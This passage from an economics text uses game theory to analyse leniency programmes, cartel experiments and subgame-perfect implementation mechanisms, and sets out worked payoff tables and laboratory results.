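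With other payoffs, a fine may not rule out mutual defection. If a lone cooperator lost 3 instead of getting 0, the gain from defecting against a defector would be 4. A fine of 3 would still make mutual cooperation an equilibrium, because it exceeds the gain of 2 from defecting against a cooperator. But the fine would be less than 4, so mutual defection would also be an equilibrium, and players who distrusted each other could get stuck in it.

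Checking is rarely perfect. If the referee can confirm a true report only with probability q, a defector's expected fine is qF, so a fine of F = 3 makes cooperation dominant only if q is above two thirds.

### Two offenders and one discount

In our example, one player defects against the other and the victim can report it, but many real reports come from accomplices. In 2009 the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices financial markets, charged Raj Rajaratnam and others with insider trading at several hedge funds. One of those charged, Anil Kumar, cooperated early, paid a reduced fine and avoided prison.

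Landeo and Spier (2018), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Ordered Leniency*, analyse discounts that depend on who reports first. Two people decide separately whether to take part in an offence that goes ahead only if both agree, and each would gain b from it. If it goes ahead, each decides whether and when to report it. A report incriminates both of them. In the numerical version they later used in the laboratory, the full fine is 900. The authority detects each offender with probability 0.4 if both stay silent, and detects the silent partner with probability 0.9 if only one reports.

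The table gives the fine an offender can expect under three policies. The first to report pays 300 with strong leniency and 420 with mild leniency. The second to report always pays the full 900.

| Own choice and partner's choice | Strong leniency | Mild leniency | No leniency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent, partner silent | 360 | 360 | 360 |
| Report, partner silent | 300 | 420 | 900 |
| Silent, partner reports | 810 | 810 | 810 |
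| Report, partner reports | 600 | 660 | 900 |

The entries for silence are 0.4 × 900 = 360 and 0.9 × 900 = 810. If both report at once, each is equally likely to be first, so under strong leniency each one's expected fine is 0.5 × 300 + 0.5 × 900 = 600.

We start at the reporting stage. Under strong leniency, reporting is dominant, because 300 is less than 360 and 600 is less than 810. Both offenders report although both would prefer that neither did, so this stage is itself a prisoner's dilemma. Without leniency, silence is dominant, because 360 and 810 are both less than 900.

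Mild leniency leaves two equilibria in which nobody randomises, one where both offenders stay silent and one where both report. If the partner is silent, silence costs 360 and reporting costs 420. If the partner reports, silence costs 810 and reporting costs 660. Both offenders do better when both stay silent. (One proposition in the experimental paper states the reverse, but the paper's payoffs and introduction have it right.) Reporting is safer, though. If an offender thinks the partner will report with probability q, silence costs 360 + 450q on average and reporting costs 420 + 240q, so reporting is cheaper when q is above two sevenths. An offender who has no idea what the partner will do, and so sets q at one half, should report. Game theorists therefore call the equilibrium where both report risk-dominant.

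In the first stage, each person compares the gain b with the expected fine. Under strong leniency, they take part only if b is above 600, and without leniency only if b is above 360. Under mild leniency, the limit is 660 if they expect both to report and 360 if they expect both to stay silent. These predictions assume that people agree to an offence whenever it is profitable. It is also subgame perfect for both to refuse a profitable offence, since neither can commit it alone, but refusing is then weakly dominated.

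The authority would like to give the smallest discount that still produces reports, because a smaller discount means a higher expected fine. Let x be the fine for the first to report. The payoffs imply four ranges:

- Below 360, reporting is dominant.
- Between 360 and 480, both equilibria exist and reporting is the safer choice.
- Between 480 and 720, both equilibria exist and silence is the safer choice.
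- Above 720, silence is dominant.

If offenders choose the safer equilibrium, the authority can go up to almost 480. If they settle on the one they both prefer, it has to stay below 360. Landeo and Spier show that the best policy depends on which assumption is right, and we cannot tell which from game theory alone. They also find that the second person to report should get a discount too, but a smaller one, when the first report is too weak to make the second person's conviction likely enough.

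### What people did in the laboratory

To see which equilibrium people choose, Landeo and Spier (2018), in *Ordered Leniency*, had 288 students play the game on computers, with 48 pairs under each policy. The instructions used the neutral word "act" instead of "crime". After five practice games with different partners, each pair played once for money, with a gain between 200 and 1,600 tokens, at 29 tokens to the dollar.

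| | Strong leniency | Mild leniency | No leniency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offenders who reported | 90% | 76% | 6% |
| Offenders detected | 99% | 96% | 53% |
| Average fine per offender | 588 | 638 | 476 |
| Pairs that did not commit the offence | 19% | 17% | 27% |
| Predicted share of such pairs | 31% | 54% | 8% |

The prediction for mild leniency in the last row assumes that both offenders report.

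At the reporting stage, people came close to the solution. Most reported when reporting was dominant, and almost nobody reported when silence was dominant. Under mild leniency, three quarters chose the safer action. They also raced to report, taking less than three seconds on average under either form of leniency, although they had 90 seconds.

Mild leniency left more room for mistakes. Under mild leniency, both partners reported in 58% of the offending pairs, compared with 79% under strong leniency. Both stayed silent in only 5%, so in more than a third of the pairs only one partner reported. Given how often people reported, an offender could expect to pay about 700 tokens for staying silent and about 600 for reporting, so those who stayed silent in the hope of reaching the better equilibrium paid more on average.

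Choices in the first stage did not match the backward-induction prediction. Leniency raised the average fine but did not deter offences, and the small differences between the three policies were not statistically significant. Under strong leniency, a player who reasons backwards should turn down any gain below 600, but only 47% of the 15 pairs offered such a gain did so. The share was also 47% without leniency, where most pairs should have accepted.

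Landeo and Spier suspect that people overestimated their chances of reporting first. An offender who is sure of winning the race expects to pay 300 under strong leniency instead of 600, and so will offend for much smaller gains. They also mention that people may not have worked backwards from the reporting stage. They did not ask players how likely they thought they were to be first, so the data cannot separate the two explanations. Neither explains why 23% of the pairs above the limit refused to offend when there was no leniency. Some players may have wanted to avoid the risk of losing 900 tokens, which the model leaves out because it assumes that players care only about their average payoff.

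### Reports as a threat between partners

Leniency can also help offenders, for the same reason that a reward for reporting helped the players in our example to cooperate. Partners in crime cannot go to court, so they need another way to stop each other from cheating. The law provides one if it gives a low penalty to an offender who reports a cheating partner.

In *Leniency Policies and Illegal Transactions*, Buccirossi and Spagnolo (2005) analyse a bribe. A businesswoman pays an official, who is then supposed to do her an illegal favour. The deal happens once, so neither has a reputation with the other to protect. They can keep written evidence of the deal, which exposes both to conviction if the authorities audit them but also lets either one report the other.

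Suppose the favour is worth 10 to her, the bribe is 4, and the fine is 5 for each of them. The authorities audit the pair with probability 0.1, and anyone they convict pays the fine and loses whatever they gained from the deal.

Suppose there is no leniency and the official takes the money but does nothing. If she reports him, she pays 5 for certain, whereas if she keeps quiet, she pays 5 only after an audit, or 0.5 on average. She therefore keeps quiet, and the official's payoff is the same whether or not he does the favour. Buccirossi and Spagnolo assume that he then does not do it, and any small cost of doing it would have the same effect. Because she foresees that he won't do the favour, she never pays the bribe.

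Now suppose that anyone who reports pays no fine. If the official cheats her, reporting costs her 0 instead of 0.5, so she reports, and he loses the bribe and pays 5. If he does the favour, he keeps 4 with probability 0.9 and pays 5 with probability 0.1, for an average of 3.1, so he does it. She does not report him afterwards, because she would lose the 10 she gained. She therefore pays the bribe at the start and expects to come out 4.5 ahead, which means the leniency programme has made possible a crime that would otherwise have failed.

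The threat works only because the programme cancels the fine without paying a reward. If the official could collect a reward of more than 3.1 for reporting, he would profit by taking the bribe and then reporting her, so she would not pay it. Buccirossi and Spagnolo call programmes that cut or cancel fines without paying rewards "moderate", and note that governments often don't offer rewards because many people think it wrong to reward someone who broke the law.

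Spagnolo (2000), in *Self-Defeating Antitrust Laws*, makes the corresponding argument about firms that fix prices. If the firms compete only once, each wants to undercut the agreed price, so the agreement should fail. But if the law is moderately lenient to firms that report, a firm that sees a rival undercut it can gain by reporting the agreement. The threat to report is then credible and can hold the agreement together in a single round.

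### Cartels that last

Most cartels last for years with no known last round. In *Leniency programs and cartel prosecution*, Motta and Polo (2003) therefore model a game that goes on forever and look for subgame-perfect equilibria in which firms punish a cheat by competing from then on. They cannot use backward induction because the game has no last round to start from.

In Motta and Polo's model, firms can agree to fix prices until the authority opens an investigation, then confess together, pay the reduced fine, compete for one period and go back to fixing prices. They can also stay silent and hope the authority cannot prove its case. Confession breaks up the cartel for a while and saves the authority a long prosecution, but the reduced fine also makes colluding cheaper. Motta and Polo find that leniency is still worth having when the authority has too few resources to prevent collusion.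 In their model it must be open to firms that come forward after an investigation starts, because before then the risk of a fine is too small to make anyone confess.

In *Divide et Impera*, Spagnolo proposes rewarding the first firm that reports by giving it the fines the others pay. High enough fines could then deter cartels completely.

Bigoni, Fridolfsson and colleagues (2008), in *Fines, Leniency and Rewards in Antitrust*, tested such policies on 390 people in Stockholm and Rome. In their main versions, pairs of players set prices from 0 to 12 over many rounds, with an 85% chance of staying together from one round to the next. Each player earned 100 points at the competitive price of 3 and 180 at the best joint price of 9. A player who undercut a partner at 9 could earn 296 and leave the partner with 20. Before setting prices, the two could agree to exchange price proposals, which counted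 as forming a cartel.

Players had two chances to report a cartel, first secretly, before seeing each other's prices, and then publicly, after seeing them. A cartel that nobody reported had a 10% chance of being detected each round, and the fine was 200. The experiment compared a market without antitrust law with three policies. Under the fine policy, a player who reported still paid the full fine. Under leniency, if only one player reported, that player paid nothing. Under the reward policy, that player also received the partner's fine.

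| | No law | Fine | Leniency | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rounds with a cartel | 96% | 58% | 26% | 23% |
| Average price, all markets | 4.9 | 5.3 | 4.8 | 4.0 |
| Average price when a pair first formed a cartel | 5.9 | 7.0 | 6.7 | 5.5 |
| Players who undercut and also reported secretly | – | 0.2% | 70% | 91% |
| Cheated players who then reported publicly | – | 29% | 48% | 33% |

Fines and leniency both made cartels rarer, but the cartels that did form charged more. Leniency brought average prices only to about where they were with no law. Part of this price increase comes from a change in who forms cartels. Without a law, many players agreed on a price and then immediately undercut it, and the risk of a fine deterred some of them. But the highest prices also rose, so this cannot be the whole explanation.

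Under the fine policy, the power to report served as a threat. Reporting a cheat costs the sender 200, but a player whose partner is going to report pays 200 anyway, so reporting is a best reply to reporting. Suppose both plan to report if anyone undercuts. A player who keeps to the price of 9 gets 180 minus an expected fine of 20, or 160, while a player who undercuts gets 296 − 200 = 96. Fixing the price at 9 is therefore subgame perfect even in a single round. However, this equilibrium relies on weakly dominated reports, because a player who saw any chance that the partner would stay silent would rather stay silent too.

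When Bigoni and colleagues removed the option to report, the average cartel price in Rome fell from 5.0 to 3.6. They doubted that players had reasoned their way to this equilibrium, so they ran another version in which everyone met a new partner in each round. Reporting could bring no later benefit there, yet 32% of cheated players still reported, more than under the ordinary fine policy. These players seem to have valued the punishment itself, like Bonanno's junior partner, who would give up money to punish an unfair offer. If so, backward induction based only on their points would wrongly predict that they would not report.

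Under leniency, the threat of a public report mattered less, because the player who undercut had usually reported already. Players make a secret report when they undercut and a public report in response to being undercut. Making it cheaper to report therefore has opposite effects on a cartel, depending on whether the betrayer or the betrayed player reports first. Cartels that survived under leniency seem to have done so because players feared what would follow a secret report. Pairs rarely formed a cartel again after a secret report, and a player who had broken a cartel that had held for at least a round earned 119 points a round afterwards, compared with 160 under the fine policy.

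Rewards lowered prices the most. Players reported 118 of the 120 cartels in the same round they formed. Pairs could have made the policy harmless by taking turns collecting the reward, but none did.

In a later experiment, Bigoni, Fridolfsson and colleagues (2011, *Trust, Leniency and Deterrence*) found that under leniency a high fine strongly deterred cartels even when the authority had no chance of detecting them by itself. The only risk in that case is that a partner reports the cartel, as in our example with the referee.

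### When partners can talk freely

The players in these cartel experiments could exchange only prices, whereas real conspirators can make promises, plead and threaten. According to Brisset and Peterlé (2025), in *Impact of Leniency Programs and Follow-on Damages on Cartel Deterrence*, leniency generally reduces collusion in experiments with price messages, but in more recent ones with open chat it deters collusion no better than ordinary enforcement. Dijkstra, Haan and Schoonbeek (2020), in *Leniency Programs and the Design of Antitrust*, used open chat and found that leniency had little effect.

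Brisset and Peterlé ran their own version with 118 students in fixed pairs, who could chat for a minute before setting prices. Each round, there was a 20% chance that the authority opened an investigation, and an investigation had a 75% chance of uncovering the cartel. Players could report before or after an investigation began. All versions offered leniency, and three added compensation claims by the cartel's customers. In one of these three, the partners shared the damages. In another, the partner who had not reported paid them all, and in the third, a public fund covered the reporting player's share.

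| | Fines only | Shared damages | Damages moved to the silent partner | Public fund |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rounds with a cartel (first 10 rounds) | 27% | 48% | 59% | 35% |
| Cartel members who reported (first 20 rounds) | 30% | 11% | 13% | 18% |
| Those who reported during an investigation | 50% | 24% | 21% | 31% |

Cartels became more common when the partners shared the damages and when the silent partner bore them all. Brisset and Peterlé had expected fewer cartels, because damages make collusion more expensive. They attribute the increase to players finding it easier to trust each other when they had less to gain by reporting. The figures are rough because the 59 pairs were split between four versions, and the increase under the public fund was not statistically significant.

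Agreements reached by chat were also broken less often. In cartel rounds where the pair had agreed on a price, at least one partner undercut it only 4 to 13% of the time. In the price-message experiment, the share of cartel members who undercut ranged from 37% under leniency to 78% with rewards. The two games differ in other ways, so chat may not explain the whole gap. *Leniency experiments* (Law, Lai and Liu, 2025) reviews how far such design differences limit what laboratory experiments can show about real cartels.

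Talk does not change the payoffs, so it should make no difference under strong leniency, where reporting is dominant and anyone who promises to stay silent gains by breaking the promise. Under mild leniency, an offender does better to keep the promise if the partner keeps it too, so talk could help both stay silent. A promise is still weak evidence of what someone will do, because an offender who plans to report also wants the partner to stay silent, and pays 420 instead of 660 if the partner does. Landeo and Spier's players could not talk to each other, and 76% of them reported under mild leniency. An authority may see a lower rate among partners who can talk.

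## Reports that no outsider can check

The referee in our prisoner's dilemma could tell a true report from a false one, but often nobody outside the game can. A buyer and a seller may both see that a machine is worth far less than they had hoped, yet have no way to prove it to a judge. The judge then cannot enforce a contract that ties the price to the machine's quality, but can enforce one that ties the price to what the buyer and seller announce, because the judge can see their announcements.

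The remaining problem is getting players to announce the truth. Moore and Repullo (1988), in *Subgame Perfect Implementation*, solved it by adding moves after the announcement that make truth-telling the only solution when the players know the facts. Economists call this method subgame-perfect implementation. The designer decides what should happen in each possible state of the facts, then looks for a single set of rules whose only subgame-perfect outcome in each state is the intended one. The rules cannot refer to the facts, because no court could enforce them if they did.

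### A sale with a challenge

Aghion, Fehr and colleagues (2018), in *The Role of Bounded Rationality and Imperfect Information in Subgame Perfect Implementation*, use a version with simple numbers. A good is worth 70 to the buyer if its quality is high and 20 if it is low. It costs the seller nothing. Before either of them knows the quality, they agree that the price should be half the value, so 35 or 10. Later both see the quality, but a court does not. Their contract has these rules:

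1. The buyer announces "70" or "20".
2. The seller accepts the announcement or challenges it. If she accepts, the buyer pays half the announced value and the game ends.
3. If she challenges, the buyer pays a fine of 25 to a third party and gets a new offer. The price is now 75 if he announced "70" and 25 if he announced "20". If he takes the offer, the seller receives the new price and also the fine. If he refuses, the seller pays 25 to the third party as well, and the third party destroys the good.

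The table gives the payoffs, with the buyer's first.

| Value and announcement | Seller accepts | Seller challenges, buyer takes the offer | Seller challenges, buyer refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Worth 70, buyer says "70"** | 35, 35 | −30, 100 | −25, −25 |
| **Worth 70, buyer says "20"** | 60, 10 | 20, 50 | −25, −25 |
| **Worth 20, buyer says "20"** | 10, 10 | −30, 50 | −25, −25 |
| **Worth 20, buyer says "70"** | −15, 35 | −80, 100 | −25, −25 |

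Suppose the good is worth 70 and the buyer reports 20. If the seller challenges, the buyer gets 20 by accepting the offer and −25 by refusing it, so he accepts. The seller gets 50 by challenging and only 10 by not challenging, so she challenges, and the buyer ends up with 20. If he reports 70 instead, the seller does not challenge, because he would refuse to pay 75 and she would lose 25. The buyer then gets 35, so he reports the truth.

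Now suppose the good is worth 20 and the buyer says "20". If the seller challenged, the buyer would get −30 by taking the offer and −25 by refusing it, so he would refuse. The seller would then get −25, but she gets 10 if she stays silent, so she does not challenge. The buyer also gets 10, whereas saying "70" would have given him −15.

The buyer has already paid the fine when he gets the new offer, so he compares only the new price with what the good is worth to him. At a price of 25, he buys a good worth 70 and refuses one worth 20. A seller who challenges expects him to buy but risks a refusal.

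Three conditions make this work. Let v be the buyer's value, p the price if the seller accepts the announcement, c the new price after a challenge, and F the fine. The subscripts H and L mean high and low.

- **Counter-offer condition.** The buyer must take the new offer after a false "low" and refuse it after any true announcement: v_L < c_L < v_H < c_H.
- **Appropriate-challenge condition.** The seller must gain by challenging a lie and lose by challenging the truth: c_L + F > p_L, while p_L and p_H are both greater than −F.
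- **Truth-telling condition.** The buyer must do better by telling the truth. With a high-value good this requires v_H − p_H > v_H − c_L − F, or F > p_H − c_L. With a low-value good it requires p_H > p_L.

With these prices, the truth-telling condition only requires a fine above 35 − 25 = 10. Aghion and colleagues chose a fine of 25 to leave a wide margin, and they gave it to the seller after a justified challenge to give her a strong reason to make one.

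### Why the players must move in turn

The game also has a Nash equilibrium in which the buyer lies. When the good is worth 70, he says "20" and plans to refuse any new offer, and the seller never challenges. He gets 60, his highest possible payoff. She gets 10, and would get −25 by challenging. His plan to refuse is an empty threat, like the incumbent's price war in the entry game. After a challenge, he would get 20 by accepting the new offer and −25 by refusing it, so subgame perfection rules out this equilibrium.

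No game in which both players move once, at the same time, could do the job without help from a stricter solution concept. Eric Maskin proved this in general, and the proof is short for our example. Suppose such a game has an equilibrium in which the buyer pays 10 when the good is worth 20. His payoff is 10. Any other strategy he could choose gives him the good with some probability x, in return for some payment t, and it cannot be better for him, so

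20x − t ≤ 10.

If the good is worth 70 instead, the same strategy gives him 70x − t, which is 50x more and therefore at most 60. His original strategy already gives him 70 − 10 = 60, so he still has no reason to switch. The seller's payoffs do not depend on the quality, so she has no reason to switch either. Paying 10 is therefore an equilibrium in both cases, and the contract cannot guarantee a price of 35.

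The rule here is not Maskin monotonic. A rule for choosing outcomes is Maskin monotonic if it keeps an outcome whenever the facts change without lowering that outcome in anyone's ranking. A change from low to high quality makes "buy at 10" no less attractive to anyone, yet the buyer and the seller want to abandon it. Most rules for sharing gains have this problem. Moore and Repullo give the example of households that pay for a bridge in proportion to how much they want it.

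### The general mechanism

Moore and Repullo also describe a version for any decision that affects two people who can pay each other money. Person 1 announces his preferences. Person 2, who knows them, either agrees or names different ones. If she disagrees, person 1 pays a large sum Δ and chooses between two options. The designer has picked these so that he prefers one if his announcement was true and the other if hers is. She receives Δ if he chooses the option that fits her announcement, and pays Δ too if he chooses the one that fits his. If she agrees, the two swap roles, and once both announcements have been accepted, the rule determines the decision and the payments.

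Any rule can work if Δ is large enough and there is a limit to how much anyone can gain or lose from the decision itself. Each person's preferences need to be known to only one other person. With three or more people, the payments after a false challenge can go to a group member who is not involved in it, so no outsider is needed to collect them.

Moore and Repullo prove a broader theorem without the assumption about money. If there are at least three people and at least one divisible good that people always want more of, rules with no more than three stages can implement almost any choice. They admit that the mechanisms in this proof are far from simple. Players move simultaneously at each stage and may name any whole number, and whoever names the highest number chooses the outcome. Moore and Repullo meant these mechanisms to show what is possible, not to be used in practice.

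The simpler mechanism had more influence because it raised a question about why firms are organized as they are. Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart argued in 1986 that a company may buy its supplier because the two cannot write a contract about quality that a court can enforce. Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole replied in 1999 that a three-stage mechanism of this kind could replace the missing contract. If so, it is puzzling that companies hardly ever use one.

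### Workers who report on each other

An employer who cannot see how hard people work has the same problem as the court. *Unique Implementation of Incentive Contracts with Many Agents* (Ma, 1988) showed that if the workers can see one another's effort, the employer can use their reports to get the best possible effort, at the lowest possible cost, as the only perfect equilibrium.

*Unraveling in a repeated moral hazard model with multiple agents* (Chandrasekher, 2015) describes a contract closely related to Ma's. Two workers each praise or accuse the other after working, but before anyone knows the output. The table shows Worker 1's pay.

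| | Worker 1 praises Worker 2 | Worker 1 accuses Worker 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Worker 2 praises Worker 1** | Full wage | Full wage plus a bonus that depends on output |
| **Worker 2 accuses Worker 1** | Slightly less than the outside wage | Outside wage |

The outside wage is what the workers could earn elsewhere, and the full wage is just high enough to make hard work worthwhile. The bonus for an accusation is negative if output is high and positive if it is low, say −1 and +3. Suppose output is high with probability 0.9 if both work hard and 0.5 if one of them shirks. Accusing a hard worker then brings 0.9 × (−1) + 0.1 × 3 = −0.6 on average, while accusing a shirker brings 0.5 × (−1) + 0.5 × 3 = +1. So each worker wants to accuse the other only if the accusation is true, and the employer doesn't need to check it.

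Two workers might agree to shirk and praise each other, so that each collects the full wage without effort. The agreement fails because each could get the bonus as well by accusing the other. The same holds if the employer offers the contract for a fixed number of years. Any such agreement would have a last year in which the workers cover for each other, and either would gain by breaking it that year. As in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a known last round prevents cooperation, which here benefits the employer.

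If the job has no known end, patient workers can keep an agreement to shirk and cover for each other until someone makes an accusation, and then never cover for each other again. Chandrasekher therefore adds an audit. The employer compares recorded output with what hard work should produce and, if the gap is too large, pays slightly less than the outside wage from then on.

The table also has an unwanted equilibrium in which two hard workers accuse each other, because a worker who expects to be accused does slightly better by accusing back. Ma's own contract avoids this, but his employer gets a separate signal about each worker's effort, while Chandrasekher's employer sees only the joint output. In a model with two workers, two levels of effort and two levels of output, Chandrasekher proves that any contract that treats the workers alike, allows the efficient outcome and prevents collusion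 must also have an inefficient equilibrium.

Ma shows that even if the workers cannot see each other's effort at all, the employer can add stages to an ordinary incentive contract and get a single equilibrium, though not one as good as before. If watching a colleague takes time, a worker who expects the other to work hard has no reason to watch, as Park and Song (2025) point out in *Non-Monitoring Monitoring in Teams*. Their remedy, a bonus for reports, needs evidence that the employer can check.

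### The mechanism in the laboratory

Aghion and colleagues tested the sale with a challenge on 348 students at the University of Melbourne in 2009. Half played buyers and half played sellers throughout. In each period the computer gave the buyer a sealed container, equally likely to be worth 70 or 20. The container worth 70 held 20 red balls, and the one worth 20 held 20 blue balls. The computer drew a ball to show the seller, put it back, and drew another for the buyer, so both knew the value for certain. Buyers had to say in advance what they would announce after a red ball and after a blue one.

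Each session had ten periods like this and ten in which the balls' colours could be misleading, and half of the sessions reversed the order. Nobody met the same partner twice within a set of ten periods. The instructions listed the payoffs from every combination of choices, and everyone answered practice questions before starting. The following results come from the periods with reliable colours.

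| Choice | Predicted | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer says "20" when the good is worth 20 | 100% | 97% |
| Buyer says "20" when the good is worth 70 | 0% | 31% |
| Seller challenges a false "20" | 100% | 93% |
| Seller challenges a true "20" | 0% | 5% |
| Seller challenges a true "70" | 0% | 4% |
| Buyer takes the new offer after a lie | 100% | More than 90% |

At the last two stages the students came very close to the solution, and closer with practice. At the first stage, nearly a third of the announcements about valuable goods were lies. Lying fell only a little with experience, and buyers still lied about a quarter of the time in the last four periods. Over the ten periods, 38% of buyers never lied and 11% always did. In the last five periods the shares were 61% and 17%.

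Given how sellers behaved, lying lowered a buyer's average payoff. If sellers challenge a true "70" with probability a and a lie with probability b, a buyer who responds sensibly gets 35 − 60a on average from the truth and 60 − 40b from a lie. With the rates in the table, these averages are about 32.5 and 22.6.

In a follow-up with 90 people and 30 or 40 periods, Aghion and colleagues paid buyers for accurately estimating the probability that sellers would challenge.

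| | Sellers challenge a true "70" | Sellers challenge a lie | Average payoff from the truth | Average payoff from a lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What sellers did | 9% | 85% | 29.5 | 26.0 |
| What buyers expected, on average | 30% | 59% | 16.8 | 36.5 |

A buyer who believed the numbers in the last row would want to lie, because a truthful report of 70 could lose them 25 if the seller makes a foolish choice, while lying guarantees at least 20. The buyers could follow the backward induction, but they did not trust the sellers to follow it.

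In 73% of the cases in which a buyer told the truth about a valuable good, the buyer's own stated probabilities implied that a lie would have paid more. When buyers lied, their stated probabilities implied that lying paid more in 79% of cases. Much of the truth-telling therefore seems to have come from a dislike of lying, though the mechanism was supposed to produce truth-telling without it.

Wrong beliefs of this kind can last because a buyer who always says "20" never finds out what sellers do after a true "70", just as an entrant who always stays out never sees how the incumbent responds to entry. In the follow-up, 27% of buyers lied in all of the last ten periods, and they told 64% of all lies. Game theorists call this a self-confirming equilibrium, in which everyone is right about what happens in the course of play but may be wrong about what would happen otherwise.

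To test whether fear of a foolish challenge caused the lies, Aghion and colleagues ran four more sessions, with 82 people, in which the seller could not challenge "70". Backward induction gives the same solution, because no sensible seller would use that option. But the share of lies fell by about 16 percentage points. In sessions where the colours were reliable in the second half, the share in that half was 7%. Moore found, however, that mechanisms this simple work only if the facts affect just one party's preferences, or affect both parties' preferences in perfectly linked ways.

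Earlier experiments had suggested keeping such mechanisms short. Aghion and colleagues cite a 1996 study by Martin Sefton and Abdullah Yavas that compared versions of another mechanism. The versions with 8 and 12 stages did worse than the one with 4, although in theory only the longer two should have worked.

### Slight doubt about the facts

So far the buyer and the seller have both known the value of the good for certain, and each has known that the other knows it. Aghion, Fudenberg and colleagues (2012), in *Subgame-Perfect Implementation Under Information Perturbations*, asked what happens if each instead receives a private signal of the value that is almost always right. Their example uses different numbers, but the argument also applies to ours.

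Suppose buyers always announce the truth as they see it, and the buyer's signal is much more reliable than the seller's. If the seller sees a high signal and hears "20", she trusts the buyer, so she concludes that he saw a low signal and that her own, less reliable signal must be wrong. She expects him to refuse the offer at 25 and does not challenge. The buyer can predict this. With a high signal, he can say "20", pay 10 and keep 60 on average instead of 35, so buyers will not always tell the truth.

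The opposite problem arises if both signals are equally reliable. A buyer sees a low signal, honestly says "20", and is challenged. If sellers challenge only after seeing a high signal, he can infer that one signal was high and one was low. The good is then worth (70 + 20)/2 = 45 on average, so he takes the offer at 25. But then a seller who has seen a low signal also gains by challenging, because she gets 50 instead of 10.

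Both arguments hold however rarely the signals are wrong, even if it is one time in a million, because each party draws conclusions from the other's move, and a party who sees a surprising move must ask whose signal was wrong. When both know the value for certain, no move can change what they think the good is worth.

Doubt can also bring back the equilibrium in which every buyer lies. Suppose that when the two signals disagree, the low one is nearly always right. Every buyer says "20", no seller challenges, and any buyer who is challenged would refuse the new offer. With certain knowledge this refusal was an empty threat. Now the buyer can reason that the seller saw a low signal and challenged by mistake, so the good is probably worth 20 and he should not pay 25 for it. Because sellers never challenge in this equilibrium, Bayes' rule does not restrict what he believes after a challenge,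 and his belief meets Kreps and Wilson's conditions for a sequential equilibrium. The seller does better not to challenge a buyer who would refuse, so buyers with a valuable good keep 60.

In the 2012 paper, Aghion and colleagues prove that no clever redesign avoids the problem. Take any finite mechanism, with any number of stages, that implements a rule which is not Maskin monotonic. Then there are arbitrarily small doubts under which it also has a sequential equilibrium with a wrong outcome. The proof has the same structure as the example:

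1. Because the rule is not Maskin monotonic, an equilibrium that gives the right outcome for one state of the facts is also a Nash equilibrium in some other state, where its outcome is wrong.
2. This second equilibrium is not subgame perfect, since the mechanism works when the players know the facts. It must depend on an empty threat.
3. A slight doubt, of a suitable kind, lets the player who makes the threat believe after a surprise that the first state is the true one. In that state, carrying out the threat is sensible.

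Rules that are Maskin monotonic can withstand slight doubt, but they do not need several stages in the first place.

The theorem shows that some slight doubts create a bad equilibrium, but it doesn't rule out a good one, and for some kinds of doubt a good one survives. In the laboratory, the two players' signals were independent and equally reliable. Aghion and colleagues calculate an equilibrium of that game for players who care only about their own money. Buyers always announce what they saw. Sellers sometimes challenge "20", whatever they saw themselves. A buyer who honestly said "20" refuses the new offer with probability 8/15, which leaves the seller indifferent between challenging and not: 7/15 × 50 − 8/15 × 25 = 10. The table gives their results for a 5% and a 10% chance that a signal is wrong. The 1% row follows from their equations.

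| Noise | Seller challenges "20" after a high signal | Seller challenges "20" after a low signal | Honest "20" announcements that end without a sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 64% | 5% | 3% |
| 5% | 66% | 29% | 17% |
| 10% | 63% | 63% | 33% |

As the noise disappears, the outcome approaches the one the contract was meant to produce. Sellers no longer challenge every suspicious announcement, but they don't need to. A buyer with a valuable good gets 60 − 40b from lying and 35 from telling the truth, so b = 62.5% is enough to keep him honest. But the damage grows quickly with the noise, in the form of destroyed goods rather than lies. The 2012 paper notes that its results about truth-telling do not rule out equilibria like this one, and cites work by Takahashi and Tercieux on when the solution of a game with perfect information remains an equilibrium outcome under slight doubt.

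### Noise in the laboratory

The Melbourne experiment tested this by putting balls of the wrong colour into the containers, one in 20 for 5% noise and two in 20 for 10%.

| | No noise | 5% noise | 10% noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer says "20" after a high signal | 31% | 46% | 52% |
| Seller challenges "20" after a high signal | 93% | 85% | 89% |
| Seller challenges "20" after a low signal | 5% | 21% | 19% |
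| Buyer takes the offer after an honest "20" | 2% | 28% | 30% |

Lies became more common and, unlike in the reliable periods, did not decline with experience. For players who care only about money, the equilibrium above predicts no lies and many more unjustified challenges than sellers actually made, especially with 10% noise. Aghion and colleagues explain the difference by spite. If buyers sometimes refuse the offer just to hurt a seller who challenged them, unjustified challenges are no longer profitable, and in the resulting equilibrium buyers lie some of the time.

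Sellers still challenged most lies, so lying remained a mistake on average. But the share of buyers who thought that a seller would always challenge a lie fell from 42% without noise to 25% with noise. Buyers also became more afraid of telling the truth, with the share who thought that a seller would never challenge a true "70" falling from 48% to 36%. Removing the seller's option to challenge "70" helped here too, but in the later half of those sessions buyers still lied 27% of the time with 10% noise.

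In another four sessions with 82 people, only one signal in a hundred was wrong. Buyers lied about as often as with 5% noise, although sellers made fewer unjustified challenges, 10% instead of 21%. The theory of slight doubt allows for this kind of jump, but the equilibrium in our table does not predict it, because in that equilibrium the contract works almost perfectly with 1% noise. Buyers seem to have responded much more to the possibility of an error than to how likely it was.

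Another way to deal with doubt is to change who owns what. The 2012 paper analyses a seller who can invest in quality but, unlike the buyer, does not learn the result. If the seller keeps the right to use the good elsewhere when the buyer turns down the price, a simple contract can bring investment close to the efficient level. Contracts without this right do worse. This supports Grossman and Hart's view that ownership matters because contracts about hidden facts are unreliable.

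### Revenge against a justified challenge

The mechanism also assumes that a buyer whose lie the seller has exposed will accept the new offer without retaliating. Refusing lowers his payoff by 45, from 20 to −25, and costs the seller 75, so he gives up 60 cents for every dollar she loses. This is equivalent to turning down $3.75 in an ultimatum game over $10, which people hardly ever do. Aghion and colleagues chose their payoffs to discourage such refusals, which may be why so few of their buyers took revenge.

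With other payoffs, revenge is cheaper. The buyer loses v_H − c_L by refusing, and the seller loses c_L + 2F, because she misses the new price and the buyer's fine and has to pay a fine herself. In our example, each dollar taken from the seller costs the buyer

45 / (25 + 2F).

That is a dollar with a fine of 10, 60 cents with a fine of 25, 36 cents with a fine of 50, and 20 cents with a fine of 100. A higher fine makes lying less attractive to a buyer who cares only about money, but it also makes it cheaper to hurt the seller. Fehr, Powell and Wilkening (2014) study this problem in *Handing Out Guns at a Knife Fight*. Using their data, Aghion and colleagues estimate that buyers would give up between 17 and 46 cents to take a dollar from a seller who had rightly challenged them.

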